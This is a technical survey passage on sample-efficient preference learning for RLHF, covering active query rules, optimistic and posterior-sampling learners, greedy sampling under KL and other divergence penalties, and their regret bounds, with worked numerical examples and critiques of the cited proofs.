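One step in the proof needs repair. To make Γ independent of the scores, Zhang and colleagues assume that the best policy under the conservative reward stays within the recorded data, but pessimism about the learned policy does not ensure this. The standard analysis of pessimistic planning allows comparison with any policy, so the proof can use π* directly. Γ then becomes an average over π*'s visits and no longer depends on which transitions have scores.

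A new score on a transition with features φ adds φφᵀ to Λ. This lowers E[u²] by exactly

E[(φ'ᵀΛ⁻¹φ)²] / (1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ' stands for the features of a random visit by the best policy. The numerator measures how much a score at φ reveals about φ'.

Suppose λ is 1 and there are two feature directions. The learner has nine scores in the first direction and none in the second, so u² is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. If the best policy uses only the first direction, another score there lowers E[u²] from 0.100 to 0.091. A score in the second direction halves u² there but leaves E[u²] unchanged. A learner that always labels the most uncertain transition would choose the second direction.

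The formula requires the states the best policy visits, which the learner could identify only if it already knew the reward. SURE, Zhang and colleagues' method, substitutes an estimate based on the current policy. It takes the transitions with the highest estimated values as targets. For every unlabelled transition, it predicts the features the current policy would encounter afterwards and measures their overlap with the targets' features. To guard against wrong value estimates, it mixes the resulting distribution with the data distribution. This gives each transition a weight ρ, and SURE requests scores for the transitions with the largest ρu²/(1 + u²).

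Even when every reward is a separate parameter, this rule differs from the exact gain, which is then ρu⁴/(1 + u²). SURE gives uncertainty less influence than the exact formula does. For example, one state-action pair might already have nine scores, while another has none and a tenth of the first pair's weight. SURE ranks the first pair higher, by 0.91 to 0.50, while the exact formula ranks the second higher, by 0.50 to 0.09.

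The difference did not matter in small test problems that satisfy the linear assumptions exactly. With 48 states, both rules needed 12 scores, out of 4,096 transitions, to reach 95% of the return available with full labels, while random selection needed 132. All the reported counts are multiples of four, so small differences between the two rules would not show.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SURE on simulated navigation and running tasks, averaging results over 50 trials. The next table gives the share of states that needed a score before the learner reached 95% of the full-label return.

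| Task | SURE | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 0.71% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random. The closest competitor in both mazes was IDRL, which selects labels that distinguish between good policies. It needed 0.32% and 0.64%. SURE's advantage also depends on the target return. To reach only 80% of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed 0.30% and random selection needed 0.36%. The scores were the simulators' own rewards, so these results do not show how well SURE works with noisy raters.

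### Comparing the most uncertain pair

For comparisons, the simplest active rule treats useful and useless directions alike. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that can choose the prompt as well as both answers. The paper's algorithm, APO, assumes linear rewards. In each round, it searches all prompts for the pair of answers with the largest √(zᵀH_t⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the two answers' features and H_t is the Hessian of the log-loss plus λI. At the end, it averages its estimates from all rounds and gives the best answer under the average.

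This rule controls the loss on every prompt at once. For a given prompt, let z be the feature difference between the best answer and the final policy's answer. The loss on that prompt is at most the average, over rounds, of the ellipsoid's radius times the uncertainty of z. In every round, the pair APO compared was at least as uncertain as z, and the determinant argument bounds the total uncertainty of the compared pairs. The loss on any prompt is therefore at most of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithms and factors of S.

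The factor √κ comes from treating all pairs alike. In the earlier example, A, B and R have rewards 5, 4 and -5. Comparisons with R add little to H_t, so pairs that include R remain uncertain. Once APO's estimates are accurate, it has to make almost 6,000 comparisons involving R for every comparison of A with B, although R is never a good answer.

Das and colleagues believe that √κ is unavoidable when the loss is measured in rewards. The later result of Ben Yahmed and colleagues casts doubt on this, since they also measure regret in rewards and κ appears only in a lower-order term. The two criteria differ, because Ben Yahmed and colleagues sum the losses over rounds and Das and colleagues bound the loss on the worst prompt. But GINOP uses estimated rewards to avoid most one-sided comparisons, and APO does not.

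Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two answers each, and the first answer is always better by log(N - 1). The feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (-1/2, √3/2). If the number of labels T is far below N, the learner probably never draws the exceptional prompt, and every label probably favours the better answer. The maximum-likelihood weights then point along (1, 0), so the learner picks the wrong answer for the exceptional prompt.

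With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%, and the loss on the rare prompt is 9.2. An active learner would identify the rare prompt's direction as unexplored. One label on that prompt and one on a common prompt would make the estimate exactly right if both labels favored the better answer.

This failure depends on judging the policy by its worst prompt. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.0009, so the example does not show that uniform sampling performs poorly on average. It is a warning for developers who care about rare prompts, such as those with safety implications.

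In the experiments, APO chose from a fixed pool of answer pairs and used the unweighted design matrix, which is cheaper to update. The unweighted matrix treats every comparison as equally informative, so it also removes the preference for one-sided pairs. On film reviews with GPT-2, a reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the pool was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data with Gemma-2B, APO's policy won 60% of comparisons against the policy from random selection, with 2,000 labels each. In that test, a second reward model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers filled more than half of the training pool with near-ties, which makes careful selection more valuable than it might be elsewhere.

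### Disagreement among policies that could be best

A learner can avoid wasting labels on R by first discarding policies that cannot be optimal. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, do this with a fixed set of recorded trajectories and a small number of comparisons. The version that they analyse is close to the rule of Kausik and colleagues, which compares the two possibly optimal policies with the largest width between them. The difference is that a policy counts as possibly optimal if, for some reward function in the set, it has the best pessimistic value given the limited data about the dynamics. The resulting bound on suboptimality again separates the data from the labels. With N recorded trajectories and K comparisons, it is of order

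√(C log(N|Q||Π|)/(N(1 - γ)²)) + √(κ d_E log(K|F|)/(K(1 - γ))).

C measures how poorly the data represent the best policy, and |Q| and |Π| count the candidate value functions and policies. |F| counts the possible reward differences, and d_E is their eluder dimension. More comparisons cannot reduce the first term, but quadrupling K halves the second, ignoring the logarithm.

The printed radius cannot be right. It limits the sum of squared differences from the best-fitting reward function to a number that shrinks like 1/√K, but the fit's own summed squared error does not shrink as labels accumulate. The formula makes sense if it limits the root-mean-square difference instead.

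The practical version of OPRIDE replaces the confidence set with an ensemble of a few reward networks trained on resampled labels, which has no coverage guarantee. It trains a value function for each network and selects for comparison the two trajectory segments whose estimated difference in value varies most across these functions. It also uses a smaller discount factor where the value estimates vary most, to limit the damage from overestimated rewards.

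With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged a normalised score of 65 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. IDRL scored 57, and a method that picks pairs that its reward models disagree on scored 30. On six maze tasks with a simulated ant, OPRIDE led IDRL by only 57 to 53.

An ablation varies how pairs are chosen while keeping the discount rule the same. Over its seven tasks, the scores average 58 for random pairs, 57 for pairs on which the reward models disagree, and 83 for OPRIDE's pairs. On a peg-insertion task, they are 14, 10 and 79. In these tests, choosing pairs by uncertainty about values worked much better than choosing them at random, while choosing them by uncertainty about rewards did not help.

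Some of the scores depend little on the learned reward. Yang and colleagues also trained the same offline algorithm with every reward set to zero, and it scored 57.5 on a pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE and 30.7 for IDRL. An offline algorithm that stays close to good recorded behaviour can do well without reward information, and a badly learned reward can lower its score.

### Asking only when more than one answer could be best

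A learner that serves users cannot choose its prompts, but it may be able to choose when to request a label. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues proposed the AURORA algorithm for this case in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023). When a prompt arrives, AURORA lists every answer that is best under some reward function in its confidence set. If the list has one entry, it shows that answer without requesting a label. If the set contains the true reward function, that answer is optimal and the round adds no regret.

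When the list is longer, AURORA draws two answers from it and collects a comparison between them. At first it draws uniformly. Once the widths of the past queries add up to about √T, it draws answers with higher estimated rewards more often.

The savings depend on the gap Δ, the smallest amount by which the best answer beats the second best on any prompt. If two answers are still on the list, some candidate prefers an answer that is truly worse by at least Δ. That candidate and f* therefore differ by at least Δ on the pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often the width can be so large. With m answers per prompt, a radius β, and eluder dimension d, the bounds are, up to logarithms:

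- regret of at most the smaller of √(mβT) and m²β²d/Δ;
- a number of queries of at most the smaller of T and m³β³d²/Δ².

If the gap is fixed, both bounds grow at most logarithmically in T. But with two answers, a radius of 10, a dimension of 10 and a gap of 0.2, the second query bound is 20 million, so it guarantees no savings in runs shorter than that. By the usual eluder lemma, a learner that always compared the widest pair would need about βd/Δ² = 2,500 queries, ignoring constants. AURORA's random draws often miss the widest pair, but they allow a √T regret bound that holds for any eluder dimension.

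Sekhari and colleagues prove that the dependence on the gap Δ and the number of rounds T cannot be improved in general. For any learner with regret of order √(mT) on every problem, there is a problem with gap √(m/T) on which it asks for feedback in a constant fraction of the rounds.

Real prompts have no common gap, since some will always have two almost equally good answers. The query bound then has an extra term, equal to β/m times the square of the number of close-call prompts. If 0.1% of a million prompts are close calls, that term is 5 million in the same example. This is more than the number of prompts, so the learner could ask on every one without exceeding the bound. AURORA may well ask less often, but the theorem guarantees savings only when close calls are extremely rare.

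The method extends to tasks with H steps by running one copy of AURORA for each step. An expert compares two actions by how much reward they would collect after each one. The regret and query bounds grow by a factor of H. The learner can outperform the expert, because someone who plays badly may still recognise which of two moves leaves them in a better position.

### When optimistic learners compare the wrong pairs

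Optimism should direct labels to policies that might be best, but this works only if the learner compares the pair of policies whose confidence width bounds its loss. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that three recent algorithms for online RLHF (VPO, XPO and SELM) can violate this condition. Each algorithm picks the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood plus a bonus for how much the best policy could gain over a fixed baseline policy. The bonus serves the same purpose as choosing the most favourable member of a confidence set.

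These algorithms also subtract a penalty from each policy's value, equal to η times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Under a reward function f, the best policy then gives each answer x a probability proportional to π_ref(x) exp(f(x)/η). A small η makes the policy concentrate sharply on the answers with the highest rewards. (Li and Yan write β for η and r_max for the largest reward difference, 2S.)

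The first example uses VPO, which draws both answers from its current policy. Suppose A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The baseline chooses A with probability above 1/2. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include A. The label then depends only on the rewards of B and C, so it does not constrain A's reward.

The bonus is largest when A has the lowest possible reward and B or C the highest, because the baseline mostly gives A. Under that reward function, the next policy gives A with probability below e^(-2S/η). Both answers in the next comparison come from this policy, so they are almost certainly B or C again. The new label then does not constrain A's reward either, so the same thing happens in the next round.

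Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round from round 2 to round e^(2S/η)/2. With η = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds for a reward range (2S) of 1 and about 243 million for a range of 2.

The one-round inequality for optimism explains the failure. It bounds the loss by the width between the chosen policy and the baseline, but VPO's labels compare the chosen policy with itself, so that width never shrinks. The construction proves that VPO can fail in this way, but not that it usually does, because it needs a baseline that already favours the best answer and a reward class in which labels on B and C give no information about A.

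One fix is to draw one of the two answers from a baseline, but Li and Yan's second construction shows that this can also fail if the baseline is poor. They describe XPO and SELM as using the reference policy as the baseline. In the construction, answer A has reward 2S, B has 2S - 2, and C has 0. The reference policy gives A and B with probability 1/M each and C otherwise. Nearly every comparison is then between C and either A or B, and C nearly always loses. As long as C keeps losing, the most favourable reward function gives A and B the same maximal reward, so the policy chooses them equally often. With probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 per round until round M or e^(2S)/2, whichever comes first. The 0.01 bound is loose when η is small, because about half the answers are then B and the loss is close to 1. The same problem arises when A and B are compared only with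 R.

The proposed algorithm addresses this by using its previous policy as the baseline, so the baseline improves as the algorithm learns. In each round, it compares an answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and it measures the optimistic bonus relative to the previous policy. The labels therefore reduce the width for the same pair that the bonus depends on. As the policies improve, both answers become competitive and comparing them becomes more informative.

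If the reference policy does not strongly favour answers that people clearly dislike, the regret is of order T^((η+1)/(η+2)), with no exponential dependence on S or 1/η. The exponent is 1/2 when η is zero, 0.52 when it is 0.1 and 2/3 when it is 1. The earlier algorithms have regret bounds of order √T, but their constants grow exponentially. Li and Yan conjecture that regret must grow somewhat faster with T if the exponential factors are removed. For the small η that developers use (about 0.01 to 0.02 in InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF), the difference would hardly be noticeable.

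The guarantee covers a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and the bound grows with the square of the length of that list. A language model can give so many different answers that the bound is vacuous, so the lower bounds are the more useful part of the result. They reveal a design error that a developer can fix without relying on the new rate. Labels should compare the chosen policy with whatever policy the optimistic bonus uses as its baseline, and that baseline should be good.

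### Choosing between scores and comparisons

When both scores and comparisons are available, the learner must also decide which to request. Suppose it wants to estimate the reward difference between two options, and scores have noise of standard deviation ν. If it splits n scores evenly between the options, the variance of its estimate is 4ν²/n. With n comparisons, the variance is about 4/n when the options have nearly equal rewards, so comparisons are better if ν is above 1 and scores if it is below. When the reward difference is 4, the variance from comparisons rises to about 57/n, and scores are better for any ν below about 3.8.

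If raters only approve or reject single answers, the number of labels needed to learn the difference between two rewards also depends on how high the rewards are. Raters approve of answers with rewards of 5 and 4.5 almost every time, so learning the difference from approvals takes more than a hundred times as many labels as learning it from comparisons.

*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* gives an algorithm for this choice, HyTS-GLB, which aims to identify the best option with an error probability of at most δ, using as few queries as possible. The learner combines both kinds of feedback in one confidence set and allocates its queries following Track-and-Stop, a method Garivier and Kaufmann introduced in 2016. It uses its current estimate to compute target proportions for all possible queries, both single options and pairs. These proportions form a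 minimax design, which makes the worst remaining uncertainty as small as possible. The learner then steers its queries towards the targets and stops when the confidence set identifies a single best option.

The number of queries is at most of order T*log(1/δ) as δ tends to zero, where T* depends on the true weights and on the available kinds of feedback. Adding a second kind cannot increase the optimal T*, because the learner could always ignore it. A second version of the algorithm assigns a price to each kind and minimises total cost rather than the number of queries. For example, if a comparison costs half as much as a score, comparisons are the better choice for close contenders whenever ν is above 0.71. In the experiments, the hybrid learner needed fewer queries than learners restricted to one kind of feedback, and the cost-aware version shifted its queries when the prices differed.

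The ellipsoid biases this calculation against comparisons. To allow for the changing slope of the sigmoid, the proof divides the information in a binary judgement of one option by 2(1 + S), and the information in a comparison by 2(1 + 2S). With S = 2, a comparison counts for only 60% as much as an approval with the same slope and features. This difference comes from the proof's safety margin, not from the labels, so an allocation based on this matrix may include fewer comparisons than would be best.

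## Can a learner do without an explicit confidence set?

An optimistic learner must find the most favourable reward function in its set for every policy it considers, which is intractable for most classes. Yang and colleagues replaced the set with an ensemble of reward networks, which has no coverage guarantee. A learner can also avoid the search and keep a regret bound. It can draw a reward function at random and act on it, or it can pursue an objective that penalises departures from the reference policy, because good policies for that objective try many answers anyway. The proofs for both methods still use a confidence set.

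### Acting on one plausible reward function

Posterior sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, starts from a prior distribution over the candidates. After each label, the learner multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigned to that label. At the start of round t, the weight of f is proportional to its prior weight times exp(-L_t(f)). The learner draws one candidate according to these weights and plays the policy that is best under it.

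In the four-candidate example, suppose A has won seven of ten comparisons with B and the prior weights are equal. The posterior probabilities are then 41% each for f1 and f4, 18% for f3 and 0.7% for f2. The learner draws f4, under which C is the best answer, in about 41% of rounds.

This randomness fixes the greedy learner's failure. In the earlier example, f4 was true but an unlucky label had put f1 ahead by 1.81, so a greedy learner never tried C again. A sampling learner draws f4 with probability 14% in each round, so it returns to C after about seven rounds on average.

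The proof assumes that f* itself comes from the prior. Given the labels so far, f* and the drawn function f_t then have the same distribution. The advantage of π_t over π₀ under f_t therefore has the same expected value as the advantage of π* over π₀ under f*, which gives

E[f*(π*) - f*(π_t)] = E[(f_t(π_t) - f_t(π₀)) - (f*(π_t) - f*(π₀))] ≤ E[ω_t(π_t, π₀)] + 8Sδ.

The inequality holds because f_t and f* each lie in F_t with probability at least 1 - δ, and their disagreement about a pair never exceeds 4S. The eluder argument then bounds the sum of the widths as before. Since the learner never computes F_t, the proof can use the smallest valid set. A larger radius would weaken the bound without changing the learner's behaviour.

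The drawback is that this bound averages over the prior, whereas the earlier guarantees hold for every f* in the class. With a uniform prior over a finite class, the expected regret for any particular f* is at most |F| times the average, which is tolerable with four candidates but too loose to be useful with a million.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, extend posterior sampling to trajectories. Their candidates are action-value functions Q, where Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In each episode, the learner draws one Q, follows the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous episode's policy. The regret is of order

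H√(dTβ), with β = 98κ² log(2HN/δ).

N is the bracketing number of the class, which is similar to the covering number. d is an eluder dimension for Bellman errors, where a Bellman error is the gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the best expected Q at the next step. The growth with √T is the same as for methods that search a confidence set.

However, the proof relies on demanding conditions. It enlarges the class to include every posterior that could arise, and assumes the enlarged class is closed under the equation that links Q at successive steps. A linear class stays linear when enlarged, but with a finite class, T binary labels can produce up to 2^T different posteriors, so the logarithm in β can grow in proportion to T. Feng and Fu concede that the regret bound may then be linear in T. The likelihood of a candidate Q also depends on the dynamics, which the analysis treats as known.

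For the sigmoid, κ is always at least 4, so their value of 2 is wrong. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give the correct value, 2 + e^H + e^(-H), when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The regret bound is proportional to κ.

### Noise that keeps planning tractable

Like PROSTO, Wu and Sun's algorithm adds noise because the usual exploration bonus depends on the whole trajectory τ. With linear rewards, that bonus is proportional to √(φ(τ)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features over all steps and Σ is the design matrix of past comparisons. Because of the square root, the bonus does not split into a sum of per-step bonuses.

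A randomly drawn weight vector θ gives each step its own reward, φ(s, a)ᵀθ. The learner can then use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and stores the value of each action in each state at each step. With two states, two actions and four steps, it stores at most 16 values, whereas PbOP would have to search about 2⁸⁵ policies.

Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes that rewards and dynamics are linear in d known features. Each episode has four steps.

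1. Fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood and add Gaussian noise with covariance σ²Σ⁻¹.
2. Working backwards, estimate the future value at each step by least squares, and add noise to these estimates too.
3. Play the best policy under the noisy estimates, and run the previous episode's policy for comparison.
4. Request a label only if two random draws of the reward weights disagree about the pair of trajectories by more than a threshold ε on average.

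The learner still needs to know how large a confidence set would be, because σ has to match the ellipsoid's radius. If σ matches and a policy's estimate is too low by the full radius, the noise still raises it to the true value or above in about 16% of draws, which is frequent enough for the learner to keep testing policies that might be good. Where data are very sparse, noise could make the value estimates far too large, so PR-LSVI replaces them with the highest total reward still possible.

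Unlike the bounds for posterior sampling, the regret bound holds for every f*. With γ = √(κ + B²), where B limits the length of the weight vector, it is of order

εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

up to logarithms, and the number of labels is of order d⁴γ⁴/ε². Suppose ε shrinks like T^(-1/4). Regret then grows like T^(3/4) and the number of labels like √T. For regret of order √T, ε must shrink like 1/√T, and the label bound no longer promises any savings.

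Wu and Sun present PR-LSVI as the first algorithm for trajectory comparisons with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time. With ten features and ten steps per episode, however, the last term of its regret bound alone exceeds 10²⁰, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 10¹⁹ episodes. For nonlinear classes, they propose posterior sampling over both rewards and dynamics, with bounds that again average over a prior.

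### The KL-regularised objective

The other way to avoid the search relies on a KL penalty, as in Li and Yan's setting. The reference policy π₀ is usually the model as it was before RLHF. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write the regularised value of a policy as

J(π) = f*(π) - KL(π‖π₀)/η.

A large η means a weak penalty. (Li and Yan multiply the divergence by a coefficient instead, so the η in the discussion of their work is 1/η here.)

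For any reward function f, define the policy

π_f(x) = π₀(x) exp(ηf(x)) / Z_f,

where Z_f makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Solving this formula for f* and substituting the result into J gives, for a single prompt,

J(π) = [log Z_f* - KL(π‖π_f*)]/η.

The divergence is zero when π equals π_f* and positive otherwise, so π_f* is the optimal policy. Any other policy π is suboptimal by exactly KL(π‖π_f*)/η.

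### Why the loss depends on squared errors

Suppose the learner plays π_f̂, the optimal policy for its estimate f̂. Blend the two reward functions as f* + s(f̂ - f*), with s between 0 and 1, and let V(s) be the variance of the error f̂ - f* under the optimal policy for the blend. Expanding the divergence gives

suboptimality = η ∫₀¹ s V(s) ds ≤ (η/2) max V(s).

Wu, Yang and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound of η times the mean squared error under the optimal policy for one such blend. The variance does not change if f̂ is too high by the same amount for every answer to a prompt, so the learner can estimate everything the variance depends on from comparisons.

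When two answers have a true reward difference of 1, the reference policy is uniform and η = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. A learner that estimates the difference as 0.8 gives it 69% of the time and has a suboptimality of 0.0042. Halving the error, with an estimate of 0.9, reduces the suboptimality to 0.0010, about a quarter of its previous value.

Without the penalty, a small error can change which answer looks best, and the policy then moves all its probability to the wrong answer. The loss can be as large as the error. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly, and a small change near the optimum causes almost no loss.

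The difference is large when summed over rounds. If the width in round t is 1/√t, the widths over 10,000 rounds add up to 199, while their squares add up to 9.8. In general, the eluder lemma bounds the k-th largest squared width by B d_E/(k - d_E), so the squared widths sum to at most order B d_E log T. This avoids the Cauchy-Schwarz step that introduces the √T.

### Why greedy sampling explores

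In each round, the algorithm that Wu, Yang and colleagues analyse fits the maximum-likelihood candidate f̂, draws one answer from π_f̂ and another from π₀, and collects a comparison between them. It adds no bonus and does not draw a reward function at random.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(ηf(x)) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z_f. Every policy that could be optimal therefore gives each answer a probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy π₀. So the learner gives positive probability to every answer that π₀ might give, however wrong f̂ is.

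In the earlier case, f4 is true but f1 leads by 1.81. With η = 1 and a uniform reference over A, B and C, the optimal policy for f1 still gives C 9% of the time. The reference gives C a third of the time, so 36% of comparisons pair C with a different answer. The labels from these comparisons reduce f1's lead by an average of 0.35 per round, which erases it in about five rounds.

Most of the exploration in this example comes from the reference policy. At η = 10, the optimal policy for f1 would give C about twice in a billion draws, but the reference would still give it in about a third of rounds. The regret bound covers only the answers from π_f̂. If users see both answers, the fixed reference again adds a constant loss per round, about 0.12 in the two-answer example above.

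With a fixed set of comparisons, greedy choice also works without pessimism. The number of labels that guarantees a suboptimality of ε is

6η e^(2η+1) C log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of candidates and C measures how well the data represent pairs of answers from the reference policy. For η = 1, C = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 200,000 labels. Halving ε doubles the number, whereas it would quadruple under the usual 1/ε² rate. Data that represent the reference well also represent every policy that could be optimal, because all of these policies stay close to it.

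### Where the confidence set remains

The proof for online learning builds a confidence set around f̂ that the algorithm never uses.

1. The set contains every candidate whose reward differences on the compared pairs are close to those of f̂ in summed squares. Its radius is of order log(NT/δ), which pays for a union bound over N candidates and T rounds.
2. With probability at least 1 - δ, the set contains f* in every round. The disagreement between f̂ and f* about any pair is then at most the set's width.
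3. The suboptimality is at most η times the mean squared width over pairs with one answer from π₀ and one from the optimal policy for a blend of f̂ and f*.
4. The learner's data come from π_f̂ instead of the blend's policy. Both policies are within a factor e^η of π₀, so replacing one with the other costs at most a factor of e^(2η).
5. The eluder argument sums the squared widths.

Wu, Yang and colleagues state the resulting regret as being of order

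e^η d log(NT/δ),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up squared surprises. For linear rewards, d and log N both contain a factor of log T, so the regret grows like (log T)².

The exponential factor grows as regularisation weakens. At η = 10, e^η is about 22,000, and the constant in the appendix, 4η e^(2η+1), is about 5 × 10¹⁰. With that constant, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret in any run shorter than about 800 billion rounds, even with two candidates and d = 1. One step also mistakenly divides by the sigmoid's smallest slope instead of its square, and correcting this makes the constant about five times larger.

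Practical values of η are higher. InstructGPT's KL coefficients correspond to η between 50 and 100, and e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹. Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether a better proof for greedy sampling could remove this factor.

Their simulations suggest that greedy sampling adds little regret when regularisation is strong. Each problem had six possible answers and a reward function with 25 unknown weights, and the results average five runs at η = 1. The regret curves for greedy sampling and two optimistic learners with different bonus sizes had very similar shapes, though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret by the end. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, e^η is only about 20 at η = 3, so these runs don't test values of η large enough to make the bound useless.

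### Logarithmic regret against which target?

All this regret is measured against the regularised optimum π_f*, whose reward can be far below the best available. For example, suppose the reference policy gives the best answer, with reward 1, to 1% of prompts and gives answers with reward 0 to the rest.

| η | How often the regularised optimum gives the best answer | Reward it loses per round | e^η | Constant in the proof |
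|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.97 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.83 | 20 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.40 | 150 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 22,000 | 53 billion |

At η = 1, the learner soon matches a policy that almost never gives the best answer. Over 10,000 rounds, that policy loses about 9,700 in reward, but regularised regret counts none of this loss.

Logarithmic regret is therefore compatible with the known lower bounds of order √T for ordinary rewards. If the reference gives the best answer with probability q, the regularised optimum loses at most log(1/q)/η of reward per round. A learner whose regularised regret is of order ηd log T could choose η to balance that regret against the loss from regularisation. The best η and the total loss in reward are then both of order √T, up to logarithms. If the regret bound instead contains e^η, the learner can raise η only in proportion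 to log T before the bound exceeds T, so the guaranteed loss per round falls only like 1/log T.

The usefulness of the faster, logarithmic rate depends on why the developer penalises distance from the reference policy. If the reason is that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, the regularised optimum is a sensible target. The rate is less useful to a developer who wants the highest true reward, because it comes mostly from choosing an easier target.

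### Cyclic preferences without the exponential factor

Wu, Yang and colleagues also treat preferences that no reward function can represent. The target is then a regularised equilibrium between two competing policies, each with its own KL penalty, and the learner looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(x) exp(ηP(x)), where P(x) is the answer's chance of beating an answer from the same policy. Regret is still logarithmic, but the proof must also account for the opponent's response. The constant in the regret bound grows like e^(9η) and is above 10⁴³ at η = 10.

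Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor for a narrower family of preferences. In their model, x beats x' with probability

μ(φ(x)ᵀ Θ φ(x')),

where μ can be the sigmoid and Θ is an unknown d-by-d matrix with Θᵀ = -Θ. The model allows cycles. With two features and 1 and -1 as the off-diagonal entries of Θ, place three answers at equal angles around a circle of radius 1. Each answer then beats the next with probability 70%.

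Let θ_err be the error in the estimate of Θ, and let m be the mean squared length of θ_err φ(x) when x comes from the learner's policy. The proof bounds X, the learner's loss against its strongest opponent, in three steps.

- When the policy plays against itself, the errors cancel to first order because θ_err has the same antisymmetry as Θ. The first-order error therefore comes only from the distance D between the learner's policy and the opponent's, and is at most D√m/4 for the sigmoid.
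- Moving away from the learner's policy costs the opponent an increasing penalty, so a distant opponent can be the strongest only if X is large. For the KL penalty, D is at most √(2ηX).
- Substituting this limit gives an inequality of the form X ≤ a√X + b, like the one in GINOP's proof. Solving it gives X ≤ (1/4)(η/2 + 1)m.

At η = 10, the factor in front of m is 1.5. The argument doesn't use a formula for the optimal policy, so it works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic.

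To turn this into a regret bound, Lee, Hong and colleagues assume that the features of the available answers are sufficiently diverse, as measured by a constant C_min > 0. Greedy sampling then has regret at most of the order of the smaller of

ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min and d²√T/√C_min,

up to further logarithms. The diversity assumption does the work that the factor e^η did before. Ignoring constants, with d = 10, η = 10 and C_min = 1, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only after about 500 billion rounds. In shorter runs, the guarantee is the familiar √T.

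For problems with many features, they also analyse a learner that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. If Θ has rank at most 2r, its regret is at most of order √(ηrT)/C_min², which does not depend explicitly on the number of features. However, this learner gives up the logarithmic rate.

### Other penalties

KL divergence is one of a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each penalty is the average of g(w) under the reference policy π₀, where w = π(x)/π₀(x) is the ratio of the probabilities that π and π₀ give to an answer x, and g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. We write g instead of the usual f because f already denotes a reward function.

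*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an optimistic learner has regret of order ηCd log(NT/δ) for a broad range of these penalties. The constant C measures how much the optimal policy changes when the reward changes. It is the largest value of 1/(w g''(w)) over the policies that could be optimal for some reward function in the class or for a blend of them.

| Penalty | g(w) | 1/(w g''(w)) |
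|---|---|---|
| KL, as above | w log w | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | w log w + (w - 1)² | 1/(1 + 2w) |
| KL in both directions | w log w - log w | w/(1 + w) |
| Forward KL | -log w | w |

The two mixed penalties have C below 1, and in simulations both led to smaller suboptimality than KL alone. However, each penalty defines its own optimum, so smaller suboptimality does not necessarily mean higher reward. Forward KL can have a much larger C. For example, if the reference policy gives the only good answer 1% of the time and η = 10, the optimal policy gives it about 90% of the time, so C is about 90.

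This bound has no separate factor of e^(2η) because the learner is optimistic. If its reward estimate is never below the true reward f*, moving from f* towards the estimate shifts the policy's probability to the answers whose reward the learner overestimates most. The mean squared error is then at least as large under the learner's own policy as under the policy for any blend of f* and the estimate, so the proof doesn't need the change of policy that would add this factor. But the learner has to compute the width of a confidence set in every round to construct its bonus.

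A second algorithm avoids that computation. It most often draws the answers whose probabilities are most sensitive to errors in the reward. For KL, this means drawing from the current policy. In some rounds, it instead compares two answers, one drawn from this distribution tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from the same distribution tilted towards low ones, in case the estimates are badly wrong. The algorithm's suboptimality shrinks like d/T, where d is the number of reward parameters, but the theorem is asymptotic and does not give a sufficient number of labels.

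In simulations with ten answers and 25 reward weights, this second algorithm did better than the optimistic one. Greedy sampling was competitive with both, although Wu, Shi and colleagues prove no regret bound for it under these penalties. Their theory also excludes the pure chi-squared penalty, (w - 1)², under which the optimal policy can give an answer zero probability. A greedy learner that wrongly dropped an answer would depend on the comparison policy to try it again.

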